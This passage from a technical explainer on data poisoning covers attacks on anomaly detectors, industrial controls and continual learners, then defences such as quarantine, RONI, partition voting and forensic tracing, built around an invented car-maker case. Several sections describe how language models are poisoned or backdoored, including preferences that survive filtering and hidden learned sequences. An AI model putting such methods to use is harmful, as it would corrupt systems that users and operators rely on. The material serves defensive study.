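So far the attacker has supplied every point, which is unrealistic for a busy server. Suppose the attacker supplies only a share *s*, while honest requests average out at the original centre. A hostile point still moves the centre outwards by *r*/*n*. If the centre has already moved by a distance *d*, an honest point pulls it back by *d*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *sr* = (1 − *s*)*d*, so the shift settles near

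*d* = *rs*/(1 − *s*)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the centre shifts by at most about 0.05*r*, however long the attack continues. With *n* at 1,000, it covers 95% of that distance within about 3,150 requests, about 160 of them hostile. To hold the centre at 3*r*, the attacker would need to supply 75% of all the data.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, and can add points but not change other people's.
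- Each arriving point has the same chance *s* of being hostile.
- Honest points come from one unchanging distribution, average out at the original centre and lie within *r* of it.
- The detector accepts every honest point, even after its centre has moved.

In practice, it may be hard to guarantee that the chance of a hostile point stays constant. A server may have thousands of honest visitors by day and hardly any at four in the morning. An attacker who sends 200 points in a row at that hour moves the centre by 0.2*r*, even if those points are a tiny share of the day's traffic. A limit on how much each contributor may supply would help only if it also applied over short periods.

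Kloft and Laskov call the last assumption "rather artificial". Once the sphere has moved, some honest requests fall outside it. The detector stops learning from these requests, so they no longer hold the centre back. In a second version of the model, the operator restores a safe centre and switches learning off when the share of honest requests that set off the alarm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the average shift cannot exceed about 0.058*r*, which is only slightly more than in the first version.

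They also tested the theory on real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The hostile requests lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the sphere, so an attacker needed far less than 3*r*. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and about 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The formula was thus accurate when its assumptions held, but a burst of 200 points at night would have been enough for all of these attacks.

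### Attack detectors in industrial plants

The industrial detectors in the NIST taxonomy, which operators retrain as a plant's signals drift, use neural networks and have no such simple formula, so researchers have had to attack them in experiments. The first result was reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested a detector on recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The detector withstood poisoning in all ten relevant recorded attacks.

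Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with seven attacks from the same plant. In several, the attacker makes the water-level sensor report a low level, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs from the readings by more than a threshold throughout a short period.

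The attacker in this study controls a sensor or its cable but cannot enter the protected network behind it, so the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. The operator retrains the detector only on data that set off no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it is retrained. Kravchik and colleagues justify this generous assumption by pointing out that states often sponsor attacks on such plants.

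The simpler of their two methods resembles the attack on the centroid. The attacker starts with a normal signal and considers one halfway towards the false signal needed for the final attack. If that would set off the alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. If not, the attacker sends it, waits until the detector has learned from it, and tries to move further. All seven attacks eventually got past the detector with this method.

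The number of poisoned samples ranged from one to 39, and the detector retrained after each one. Thirty-nine rounds would take little more than a month if the detector retrained every night, but nearly ten years if it retrained every quarter. In that time, normal changes in the plant would probably undo much of the attacker's work.

The results also depended on the alarm threshold, which was 0.2 by default on a scale where normal readings span a range of one. At that setting, one of the seven attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples. At 0.1, the same attack succeeded only when the detector examined very short sequences of readings. Kravchik and colleagues found that an operator could lower the threshold to 0.05 without false alarms in this dataset, and that at lower thresholds an attacker generally needed more poisoned samples or failed. Differences in such settings may explain why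 the two studies disagree, and they make it hard to say how vulnerable a typical plant is.

Running two detectors side by side also helped. In a test on artificial signals, one detector examined sequences of two readings and the other sequences of 22. Alone, the first accepted a large false signal after eight poisoned samples and the second after five. When either could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62. Unlike two sign recognisers trained on the same mislabelled clips, these detectors learned different patterns from the same data, so one could flag a signal that the other accepted.

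In these experiments, the researchers altered recorded data, which cannot react to an attack, rather than attacking a running plant. In a real plant, the controller acts on the false water level and opens valves or starts pumps, which changes what the other sensors report. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore added a simulated chemical plant that responds to the attacker. They had to add two neural networks to the method to predict the plant's behaviour, and they stress that the plant's reactions can make poisoning easier to notice and less effective.

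### Models that learn one task after another

Continual learning aims to train a model on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, without making it forget the earlier ones. A common technique fits the model to each new task but penalises large changes to its weights. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when this technique can guarantee convergence, meaning that the model's error approaches the lowest achievable error as tasks accumulate. They assume an attacker who knows the current model and dataset and wants to make the model worse in general.

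| Tasks the attacker poisons | Size of each alteration | Kind of alteration | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of all tasks | Limited | Shifts the data in one direction | No guarantee |
| A constant share of all tasks | Unlimited | Any | No guarantee |
| A constant share of all tasks | Limited | Random noise that averages out to zero | Guaranteed with a suitable defence |
| A fixed number, however many tasks follow | Unlimited | Any | Guaranteed with a suitable defence |

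The paper's theorem shows only that, for some learning problems, no method of this kind can guarantee convergence. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" against an attacker in the cases without a guarantee. A model may also be useful without converging. For example, the centroid detector with 5% hostile data never returns to its true centre, but stays within about 0.05*r* of it.

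In any product that learns online, an attacker who shifts the data in one direction can produce the same pattern as a real change in the world, which explains the first row of the table. A defence strict enough to block the attack would also block the real change, and operators usually choose continual learning to follow such changes.

Even a large, sudden change in the weights after a new task is hard to interpret, because the task may be poisoned, or it may be clean and correcting damage from an earlier attack. To distinguish these cases, Hu and Duan use a check that compares the two most recent updates and removes the influence of everything before them. The model does not learn from a task that the check flags as suspicious. The guarantee in the table's last row depends on this check.

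*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a much weaker attacker, who controls the data for one task and has no access to the model or the other tasks. This is closer to what a single supplier of field data could do. The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leaves the labels correct. The model stores no images from earlier tasks to retrain on.

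One study compared two ways of training on the same images, some of which were corrupted. When the model trained on all classes together, corrupting some classes did not harm its performance on the rest. When it learned the classes in sequence, training on the corrupted classes damaged what it had learned before and made it worse at learning later ones. A small set of bad data can therefore do more harm when a model learns from it alone than when the same data are part of a large training set.

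As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, checking for signs of poisoning afterwards, and restoring the saved weights if the check fails. The threshold for the check comes from an early task that the operator assumes to be clean, so an attacker who starts before then could distort it. The scheme also in effect brings back a release decision after every task, even if a program makes it.

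Some robots learn in a way that falls between online learning and batch retraining. They plan their movements with a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a developer may periodically tune this model on records from robots in use. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered a small share of these records so that the model predicted wrong outcomes and the robot planned badly. The altered records stayed close to the model's normal prediction errors, and the filters they tested did not stop the attack. The attack requires write access to the records, for instance through a compromised logging system. Someone who could only put obstacles in the robot's way would have to produce the misleading records physically, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

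### Models that adapt to the inputs they are judging

Some models adjust themselves to the inputs they are classifying, a technique called test-time adaptation. In fog, for example, a camera system might process a group of images together, adjust to their low contrast, and then classify them. There are no labels and no conventional training set, so each image is both an input to classify and data for the adjustment.

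When a model adjusts its weights to each group of inputs it receives, an attacker can cause errors on other people's inputs without altering them. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that adding a small share of malicious images to a group could cause models to misclassify unaltered images in the same group. If the system returns to its stored weights after each group, the damage is limited to that group, and the attack resembles evasion more than poisoning. If it carries the adjustments forward, later users may receive wrong answers too.

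### What batching and testing would stop

An operator could collect the data, update the model once a day instead of after every sample, and test it before use. Collecting the data is not enough on its own, as the centroid example shows. Suppose the detector keeps its centre fixed while 1,000 requests arrive, then moves it to their average. If the attacker sent all of them from the edge of the sphere, the centre moves by *r*, so moving it by 3*r* still takes 3,000 points. The balance at *rs*/(1 − *s*) also stays the same, because each batch contains the same mixture of outward and inward pulls.

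The benefit comes from the test. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for perhaps 24 hours, until the operator has a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, before the detector learns from them. A shift of 3*r* would fail a test on a stored set of honest requests because, under the assumptions above, every honest request sets off the alarm once the centre has moved by more than 2*r*. The test therefore stops the large shifts in the table. A shift of 0.05*r*, which is almost big enough for the easiest of the real attacks, would cause few false alarms and probably pass.

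If the operator compares each new version only with the previous one, an attacker who shifts the model in small steps may pass every check. Comparison with a much older version would reveal the accumulated change, but some of that change may have innocent causes. The operator then has to find out why the data changed, and a daily update schedule leaves little time for that.

Attacks on industrial detectors remain largely effective when updates are batched, because those detectors already learn in rounds. A test for false alarms would not stop them either, because the attacker chooses signals that don't change how the detector responds to normal data. The operator would have to test each new version against simulated attacks, including one like the attack being prepared. This is feasible for a water tank, where a sensor can misreport the level in a limited number of ways, but much harder for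 road signs, because nobody can list in advance every sticker an attacker might use.

Other attacks would be less likely to succeed. The sudden loss of accuracy that Pang and colleagues produced should show up in a test before the damaged version enters service, although the weakness that made it possible could remain in the earlier version. A robot that plans badly should also fail a driving or handling test, even if no filter detected the altered records. Training on all stored data together, rather than only the newest data, would remove much of the harm that Pawlak and colleagues observed, but it takes more computation and requires the operator to keep the data.

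Batching also slows down an attacker who learns by trial and error. In three months, the car maker's quarterly cycle gives an attacker one attempt, while a five-hour cycle like Cursor's gives more than 400. The operator can make each attempt less informative by keeping the training schedule secret or choosing samples at random. These measures don't remove a backdoor planted at the first attempt, because the tests on a batch may not include the backdoor's trigger. Batching does restore a point at which someone can refuse an update, and the need for such a point is one reason some safety rules forbid learning in service.

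## Quarantine and checks before retraining

In the invented case, the car maker had several weeks between the April uploads and the May training run, but used them only for a spot check of the labels. It could have placed an ingestion gate there, which field data must pass before anyone may train on them. A useful gate consists of several checks in a row, because each one misses something. Suppose a batch of about 1,000,000 clips arrives, and 500 of them show three 30 signs with yellow stickers.

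### Proof of origin and quarantine

The maker can first check where each clip came from. If every car signs its clips with a secret key stored in its hardware, the maker can tell which camera recorded a clip and reject clips that were forged or altered after recording. The 500 clips still pass this check, because uncompromised cars recorded and signed them and a signature doesn't verify that the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

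The maker then quarantines the clips, keeping them apart from the training data until the remaining checks are complete. OWASP recommends separate storage areas with restricted access, including one for data collected in operation. If the training environment is also separate, the maker can check data for earlier poisoning before they enter it.

Quarantine gives other information time to arrive but does not itself reject any data. If a road crew reports in late April that someone has been putting stickers on signs, the maker can still remove the clips before the May training run. Without such a report or a further check, the clips leave quarantine unchanged.

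### Limits on cars, places and dates

The maker might next accept at most 20 clips from each car per quarter. An attacker with ten cars could then supply no more than 200 clips, or 0.02% of the batch. The limit stops a few people from flooding the training set, for instance by swerving past the same sign every day. The low percentage is only partly reassuring, because the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share, as it did in the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

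The larger problem with a per-car limit is that the attacker in the invented case doesn't need a car. Other people's cars film the stickered signs, and few of them come near the limit. A limit on how many clips the maker accepts from one place works better, because it restricts clips of the altered signs no matter which cars film them.

| Limit | Clips of the three stickered signs that get through in 90 days |
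|---|---|
| None | About 500 |
| 20 per car, if a different car films the sign each time | About 500 |
| 20 per car, if the same four commuters pass each sign every day | 240 |
| One per sign per week | 39 |
| Five per sign per quarter | 15 |

With the last limit, the attacker would have to alter 100 signs to get 500 clips accepted, which takes more work and is more likely to be noticed. The maker's clips show less variety in weather and light, but it still gets clips of every sign that gives its cars trouble.

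Dates also help the maker notice sudden changes. Thousands of cars may read a sign without difficulty for a year before it starts to cause uploads in March. The sign may just be damaged or new, but the maker has a reason to send someone to inspect it, or at least to check older clips of the same place.

These limits depend on information that makers sometimes discard, such as the vehicle identification numbers that BMW deletes. A maker could protect its customers' privacy and still count clips per car by giving each car a random code that changes every quarter. Limits per location also require trustworthy position data, since an attacker who can fake a car's position can make one sign look like many.

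Chatbot ratings have no location. The company can limit ratings per account, but accounts are often free, and the spammers who attacked Gmail used many. The closest equivalent to a location is probably the subject of the conversation. A company could limit how much its model learns from a few accounts about one obscure topic. Hillel and colleagues tested an attack aimed at such a topic.

### Screening for outliers

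Many filters look for samples that differ from the rest, because poisoned samples are "typically different than regular training samples" (NIST, 2025). Some filters group similar samples and look for odd clusters. OWASP describes another method, in which the developer trains several models on random selections of the data, runs each sample through all of them, and compares the outputs.

Such filters can catch corrupted files, crude forgeries and large numbers of near-copies, such as the ransomware mutants on VirusTotal. They are less suited to a fleet that selects clips for upload because the clips are unusual. Comparing models may also fail in the road-sign case. A random tenth of the batch would contain about 50 of the 500 hostile clips, so each model might learn the wrong label and reproduce it.

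A poisoning attack can also survive a text filter that has a full description of it, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

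Other models trained on these answers still developed the preference. The test for each model consisted of 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite ...", with the blank filled to suit the target. Models trained on answers written without the secret instruction hardly ever named the target. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Target | After random removal of 10% of the data | After a filter that knew the attack and the target | After another model reworded every answer |
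|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Neither this filter nor one based on word counts flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of filter found every poisoned sample in several simpler attacks, so a weak filter doesn't fully explain the failure. Rewording cut the preference for Reagan by more than two thirds in this model, but only from 80% to 60% in the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which understates the effect of rewording.

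An ordinary user could hardly mount this attack. In the main experiments every training sample was poisoned, whereas a user normally supplies a tiny part of the data. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Limits per contributor should therefore help a great deal. The study covers only text, and it did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning. Still, it is good evidence that a developer can't declare a dataset clean just because a filter checked every sample and found nothing.

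### Checking the labels again

The maker can also have people label some clips a second time, without seeing the first label. With 500 hostile clips in a million, the maker would need to check about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If place limits have reduced the hostile clips to 15, even 6,000 checks will probably miss them all.

A more targeted check uses the cars' own readings, which were correct for the stickered signs. If each clip includes the car's reading, the maker can list every clip where that reading differs from the label. If this happens in 2% of the batch, or 20,000 clips, people could check them all in about 170 hours at 30 seconds each. The list would include all 500 poisoned clips.

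This check would have prevented the crash in the invented case, but it fails if the car and the labelling program make the same mistake. It also misses a clean-label attack, because there is no wrong label to find.

### Rejecting samples that lower accuracy

Instead of judging a sample by its appearance, the developer can train a small trial model on it and measure the result. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed this under the name Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tested a fuller version on email:

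1. Take several small training sets from mail the developer already trusts, and pair each with a quiz set of other messages whose correct labels are known.
2. Train one spam filter on each training set as it is, and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Count how many spam and how many genuine messages each filter classifies correctly in the quiz set, and average the change that the new message causes.
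4. Do the same for a group of trusted messages, to learn how much a harmless message usually changes the result.
5. Reject the new message if either count falls by much more than usual. The limit is three standard deviations below the median change for the trusted messages.

RONI rejected every message in attacks where the attacker sends spam full of dictionary words so that the filter treats ordinary language as a sign of spam. It did badly against messages designed to block one particular future email. Even when the attacker knew every word of that email, RONI removed only a quarter of the hostile messages, and the filter still sent 66% of the targeted emails to the spam folder, compared with 86% without the defence.

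The reason, according to Nelson and colleagues, is that an attack on one future email need not affect any message available for the test. Similarly, a clip that teaches the recogniser to read a stickered 30 as 80 won't lower its score on ordinary signs. A single clip would also have very little effect on a large neural network. The maker could test all the clips from one place together, but the quiz set would still need to contain correctly labelled stickered signs.

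RONI has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It wrongly rejected about 3% of non-attack messages, and training took roughly a hundred times as long in the unoptimised experiments. With RONI, the filter recognised slightly less genuine mail (95% instead of 97%) but caught more spam (87% instead of 80%), apparently because training on some non-attack messages had made it worse at detecting spam.

### Dividing the data and taking a vote

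RONI is meant to detect hostile samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the effect of those that get through. The training data is divided into *k* groups, and a separate model is trained on each. A fixed rule assigns every sample to a group using only the sample's own contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by *k*. All *k* models then classify a new image, and the answer with the most votes wins.

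One added sample enters only one group, so it can change only one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. The result is therefore certain to survive any

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋

additions or deletions, where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner, *n*₂ is the number for its strongest rival, and the brackets mean rounding down. A rival that would win a tie counts as having one extra vote. If 40 of 50 models read a sign as 30 and eight read it as 80, and 80 would win a tie, the guarantee covers ⌊(40 − 9)/2⌋ = 15 samples. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

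Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 images of German road signs. With 50 models, the vote was right for 89.2% of test images, and for at least half of the test images it was certain to stay right after any 20 additions or deletions. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the guarantee for half of the images covered only four additions or deletions. More models allow a larger lead in the vote in principle, but each learns from less data. Each model trains on average on about 18 images of each kind of sign when there are 50 models, and on only nine when there are 100.

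*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. A guarantee against 20 samples is useless against 500 hostile clips, but a limit of five clips per sign would reduce the 500 to 15, which the guarantee covers.

The maker could go further and group clips by the sign's location. The proof requires only that a clip's group depend on the clip itself, and the location is part of the clip. All clips of one sign would then go to the same model, so an attacker who altered three signs could change at most three votes, whether cars filmed those signs five times or 500. Three changed votes can reduce a lead by at most six, so a lead of seven would be enough to keep the result unchanged.

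Several conditions could break this guarantee. If the maker keeps a fixed number of clips for each kind of sign, hostile clips displace honest ones, possibly in other groups, and each displaced clip counts as a further change. If the labelling program retrains on the new clips, one hostile clip may affect labels in every group. The stickered sign in October may be hard for all 50 models, which would make the lead smaller than for an ordinary test image. The car would also have to run 50 recognisers instead of one.

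*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several models according to a fixed plan. Further improvements to the voting may gain little, though. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, methods of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn as much as possible from few samples.

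### Letting preferences decide only by majority

Voting among models suits a recogniser that picks one answer from a list. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee for chatbots. In ordinary tuning, each rating directly changes the weights. In this method, a program generates a slightly changed model and compares it with the old one across a number of users or test questions, each counting as one vote. The program receives only the majority result, which it uses to choose the next change.

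Suppose there are *b* rounds with *s* preferences in each, and an attacker can alter up to *m* preferences per round. In the simplified case that Labiad and colleagues analyse, the chance that the attacker changes the final model is at most

*b*(2*m* + 1)/√(2π*s*)

The square root arises because the outcome of *s* independent votes varies by an amount proportional to √*s*. An attacker with *m* votes can overturn a majority only if the honest vote is almost tied, and near-ties become rarer as *s* grows. If *s* grows fourfold, the attacker needs about twice as many hostile preferences per round to keep the same chance of success, which is about half the previous share of the votes.

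In practice, the guarantee is useful only if very few preferences are altered. With a million preferences in a single round, an attacker who alters 100 of them has at most an 8% chance of changing the result. Over 150 rounds, one of the lengths used in the experiments, the limit is 18% for one altered preference per round. With eight per round, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Eight hostile users would not necessarily succeed, however. If honest users prefer one version by 52% to 48%, an attacker must change about 20,000 votes in a million to reverse the result.

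The bound also assumes that users' preferences are independent, which may not hold when many people follow the same fashion or online campaign. It covers only this kind of tuning, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses KTO or Cursor's method. The method also learns slowly. 300 rounds raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 77.3% to 78.6%. The main experiments measured accuracy and privacy, so the claim that the method protects against poisoning depends on the proof.

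### Comparing the trial model with the current one

After training a candidate for the July release, the maker can compare it with the current release on trusted data. This data should come from a separate collection, such as clips that the maker's own drivers filmed on unannounced routes and that people labelled by hand. Also comparing the candidate with a much older release would help to catch gradual drift.

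Since a backdoor shows only if the trusted data contain its trigger, the maker can search the quarantined batch for possible triggers. If many new clips share an unusual feature, such as a yellow sticker, engineers can add that feature to pictures of signs whose meaning they know. Reading a clean 30 sign correctly but a stickered one as 80 reveals a backdoor in the recogniser. This test can also catch clean-label attacks because it doesn't depend on the labels in the batch, but it fails if nobody picks out the right feature.

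Testers can question a candidate language model directly. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the replies. The judge found something wrong in every test of the plain pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questioning worked much less well on a version they then built, in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. An automated auditing tool hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. Banerjee and Aarne accordingly treat data filters and audits of the finished model as separate layers of defence, along with secure infrastructure and monitoring in use.

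### Releasing to a few cars first

The maker could send the new release to 1% of its cars and watch them for two weeks before continuing. This catches faults that show up in ordinary driving, but it may miss a backdoor. Even if the three March stickers were still in place, the 2,000 cars with the new release would pass them fewer than two times in total over the two weeks, at the earlier rate of four passes per sign per day for the whole fleet. If the stickers were gone, the cars would not pass any. The attacker can wait to use the backdoor until the whole fleet has the release.

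Keeping the previous release ready for use limits the damage once someone discovers the backdoor. After the October crash, the maker could return the whole fleet to the earlier version within days, without knowing which clips had caused the problem. Drivers would lose any other improvements in the July release. Rolling back also works only if the earlier release is clean, which the maker can establish more easily if it has lineage records, which show which clips trained each release.

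### When waiting is dangerous

All these checks take time, and a delay can lead to deaths. Suppose the cars fail to recognise a new type of barrier at roadworks, and this causes one crash a month across the fleet. Six extra weeks in quarantine would then lead to one or two more crashes. The maker can estimate the number of extra crashes but cannot put a comparable number on the risk of poisoning, so it is likely to give the crashes more weight when it sets the release date.

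Checks can also discard the data needed for a correction. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look so unlike earlier spam, which would slow the filter's learning. An outlier filter could likewise reject clips of the new barrier.

The maker can sometimes act both quickly and safely. It can respond at once without retraining, for example by setting the cars to slow down near mapped roadworks or by switching off a feature there. Its own drivers can also film the barrier on a test track, which gives engineers a small set of trustworthy clips for an urgent release. The other million clips can stay in quarantine until the next regular release.

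An urgent release that takes field clips straight from the fleet would be riskier, because an attacker can create the emergency. Someone who finds a sticker that makes cars brake suddenly could expect the maker to collect clips of that sticker and train on them in a hurry. An urgent release should therefore accept fewer clips than a normal one, and people should check every label.

The reasonable delay depends on the product. The car maker's quarterly cycle already leaves weeks for quarantine, so most of these checks would take staff time without slowing updates. A shorter delay is reasonable for a spam filter because spammers constantly change their methods, and one bad update does limited harm if the operator can reverse it quickly. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer is too short for people to review the data, but the company could hold new ratings for a few days and still update several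 times a day, using slightly older data.

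## Tracing when and how poisoned samples entered

After the October crash in the invented case, the car maker has a damaged car, a recording of a 30 sign with a yellow sticker, and a training set of several million clips. An investigator has to establish which clips caused the recogniser to read such a sign as 80, when and through which intake channel they arrived, and who supplied them, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

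| Question | Main evidence | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Which samples caused the behaviour? | The misread image, the model and the training data | About 500 clips of three stickered signs, with the label 80 |
| When did they arrive? | Stored releases, then upload dates | In April, in time for the May training run |
| Through which intake channel? | Lineage records | Automatic upload of signs read with low confidence |
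| Who supplied them? | Vehicle or account records, and evidence from outside the company | Ordinary customers, who knew nothing of the attack |

### From one error to the samples behind it

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single misclassification, meaning an input and the wrong answer the model gave. The investigator also needs the model, the code that trained it and all the training data, but doesn't have to know the type of attack or the number of poisoned samples. The method discards whatever the attack did not need:

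1. For each training sample, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to lose what it learned from that sample. "Nothing learned" here means giving every class the same probability.
2. Divide the samples into two clusters, so that samples with similar effects on the weights are together.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to give equal probabilities for one cluster and correct answers for the rest of the data. This imitates a model that never saw the cluster, at a fraction of the cost of retraining.
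4. Show the copy the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the attack did not depend on this cluster, so discard it.
5. Divide what remains and repeat, until no cluster can be split or discarded. The samples left over are the suspects.

Step 4 compares losses, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. In a test with the BadNets attack on small photographs, the original model had a loss of 0.09 (about 91% confidence in the wrong answer). Removing a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98% confidence), because poisoned samples then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Removing a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (0.1% confidence), a large enough gap that a yes-or-no test is sufficient.

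Shan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 misclassifications for each attack. In the table, precision is the share of suspected samples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method found.

| Attack | Training samples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets, large photographs | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
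| Faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label attack, small photographs | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label attack on a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These results are very good, but even a small error rate matters when the suspected samples have owners. The attack in the second row poisoned about 128,000 images, so a precision of 99.1% means that the method also wrongly flagged about 1,150 clean ones. The backdoor attacks on images poisoned 10% of the training data, whereas the hostile clips in the invented case make up at most 0.05%. The method still worked on the clean-label attacks, which used fewer samples, but the figures may not hold for 500 clips among several million.

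An attacker who knows the tracing method can try to evade it. When Shan and colleagues made the poisoned samples of one attack resemble innocent ones, the method's precision fell only from 99.5% to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%. Adding 10,000 decoy samples lowered precision to 94% and the success rate to 21%. Both tactics therefore weakened the attack much more than the tracing. On a public road, though, a sticker that fools one car in five may be enough for the attacker.

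The same procedure can help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If removing either of the first two clusters changes the wrong answer, the method can discard neither, so it treats the error as something other than poisoning. It made no mistakes on about 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors. The car maker needs this distinction early because a sticker can also fool a model that hasn't been poisoned.

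Lecture slides from Northeastern University raise two doubts. The method uses one error to analyze a whole attack, and that error may not be typical of more sophisticated attacks. It is also unclear whether step 3 removes what the model learned from a cluster, since a model might find a quicker way to output equal probabilities. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an error that leads the method to identify an innocent supplier as the source.

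### Scoring every sample separately

Influence functions are an older approach. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer left out one training sample and trained again. The usual formula, as Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give it, is

influence = *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(train)

Here *g*(train) is the gradient for the training sample, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on that sample, and *g*(test) is the corresponding gradient for the answer under investigation. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the sample also made the answer more likely. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss curves, and corrects for weights that can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

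For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient has 7 billion entries and *H* has 7 billion squared, so researchers compress both. For one model of this size, an earlier method stored 1,639 GiB of compressed gradients and took 782 seconds to answer 1,000 queries. LoRIF needed 81 GiB and 36 seconds, but its results were slightly worse. For a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF's most accurate version used 1,335 GiB and took 844 seconds. The developer must also compute a gradient for every example beforehand, and Li and colleagues have not tested the method on the far larger text collections used to first train a language model.

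The main remaining obstacle is thus accuracy rather than speed. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues removed 50 samples one at a time, retrained the model many times and compared the real effects with LoRIF's predictions. The rank correlation was about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions this accurate are useful for deciding which samples to inspect, but they would be weak evidence against any one of them.

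Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified the method further by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They tested the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, comparing the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of secure and insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, where chance would give 50%. Even at 86.5%, in a training set with a million clean samples, about 135,000 would on average outrank a bad one.

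Poisoning is particularly hard to trace with methods that score samples one at a time. If the car maker removed one of the 500 hostile clips and retrained, the other 499 would still teach the recogniser that a sticker means 80. Each clip therefore has almost no influence alone, although together they cause the crash. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, mentions this limit for groups of redundant sentences. The study checked its scores by retraining 270 small models, which would have been impractical with large ones. Shan and colleagues give the same explanation for why influence functions achieved less than 69% precision and recall in their test of the BadNets attack on small photographs. On large photographs, the calculation had not finished after 15 days.

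In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that teach a certain fact or grammatical rule, to check whether high influence scores point to the right samples. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or rule. The paper also cites earlier studies in which keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. Once the car maker has the October recording, a search for clips with yellow stickers may likewise be the quickest way to find the 500.

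Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, build such a search for coding assistants. A language model describes what is unsafe about a reported suggestion, a search program finds training files with similar code, and the language model then judges each file. They planted as few as 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, a share closer to that of field data, and report high accuracy. The method relies on the poisoned files containing the same unsafe logic as the suggestion. *Winter Soldier* (2025) shows that poisoned data need not contain what the model learns from it. Altering less than 0.005% of the training data made a language model learn a secret sequence that appears nowhere in the training text, so a search for the sequence would find nothing.

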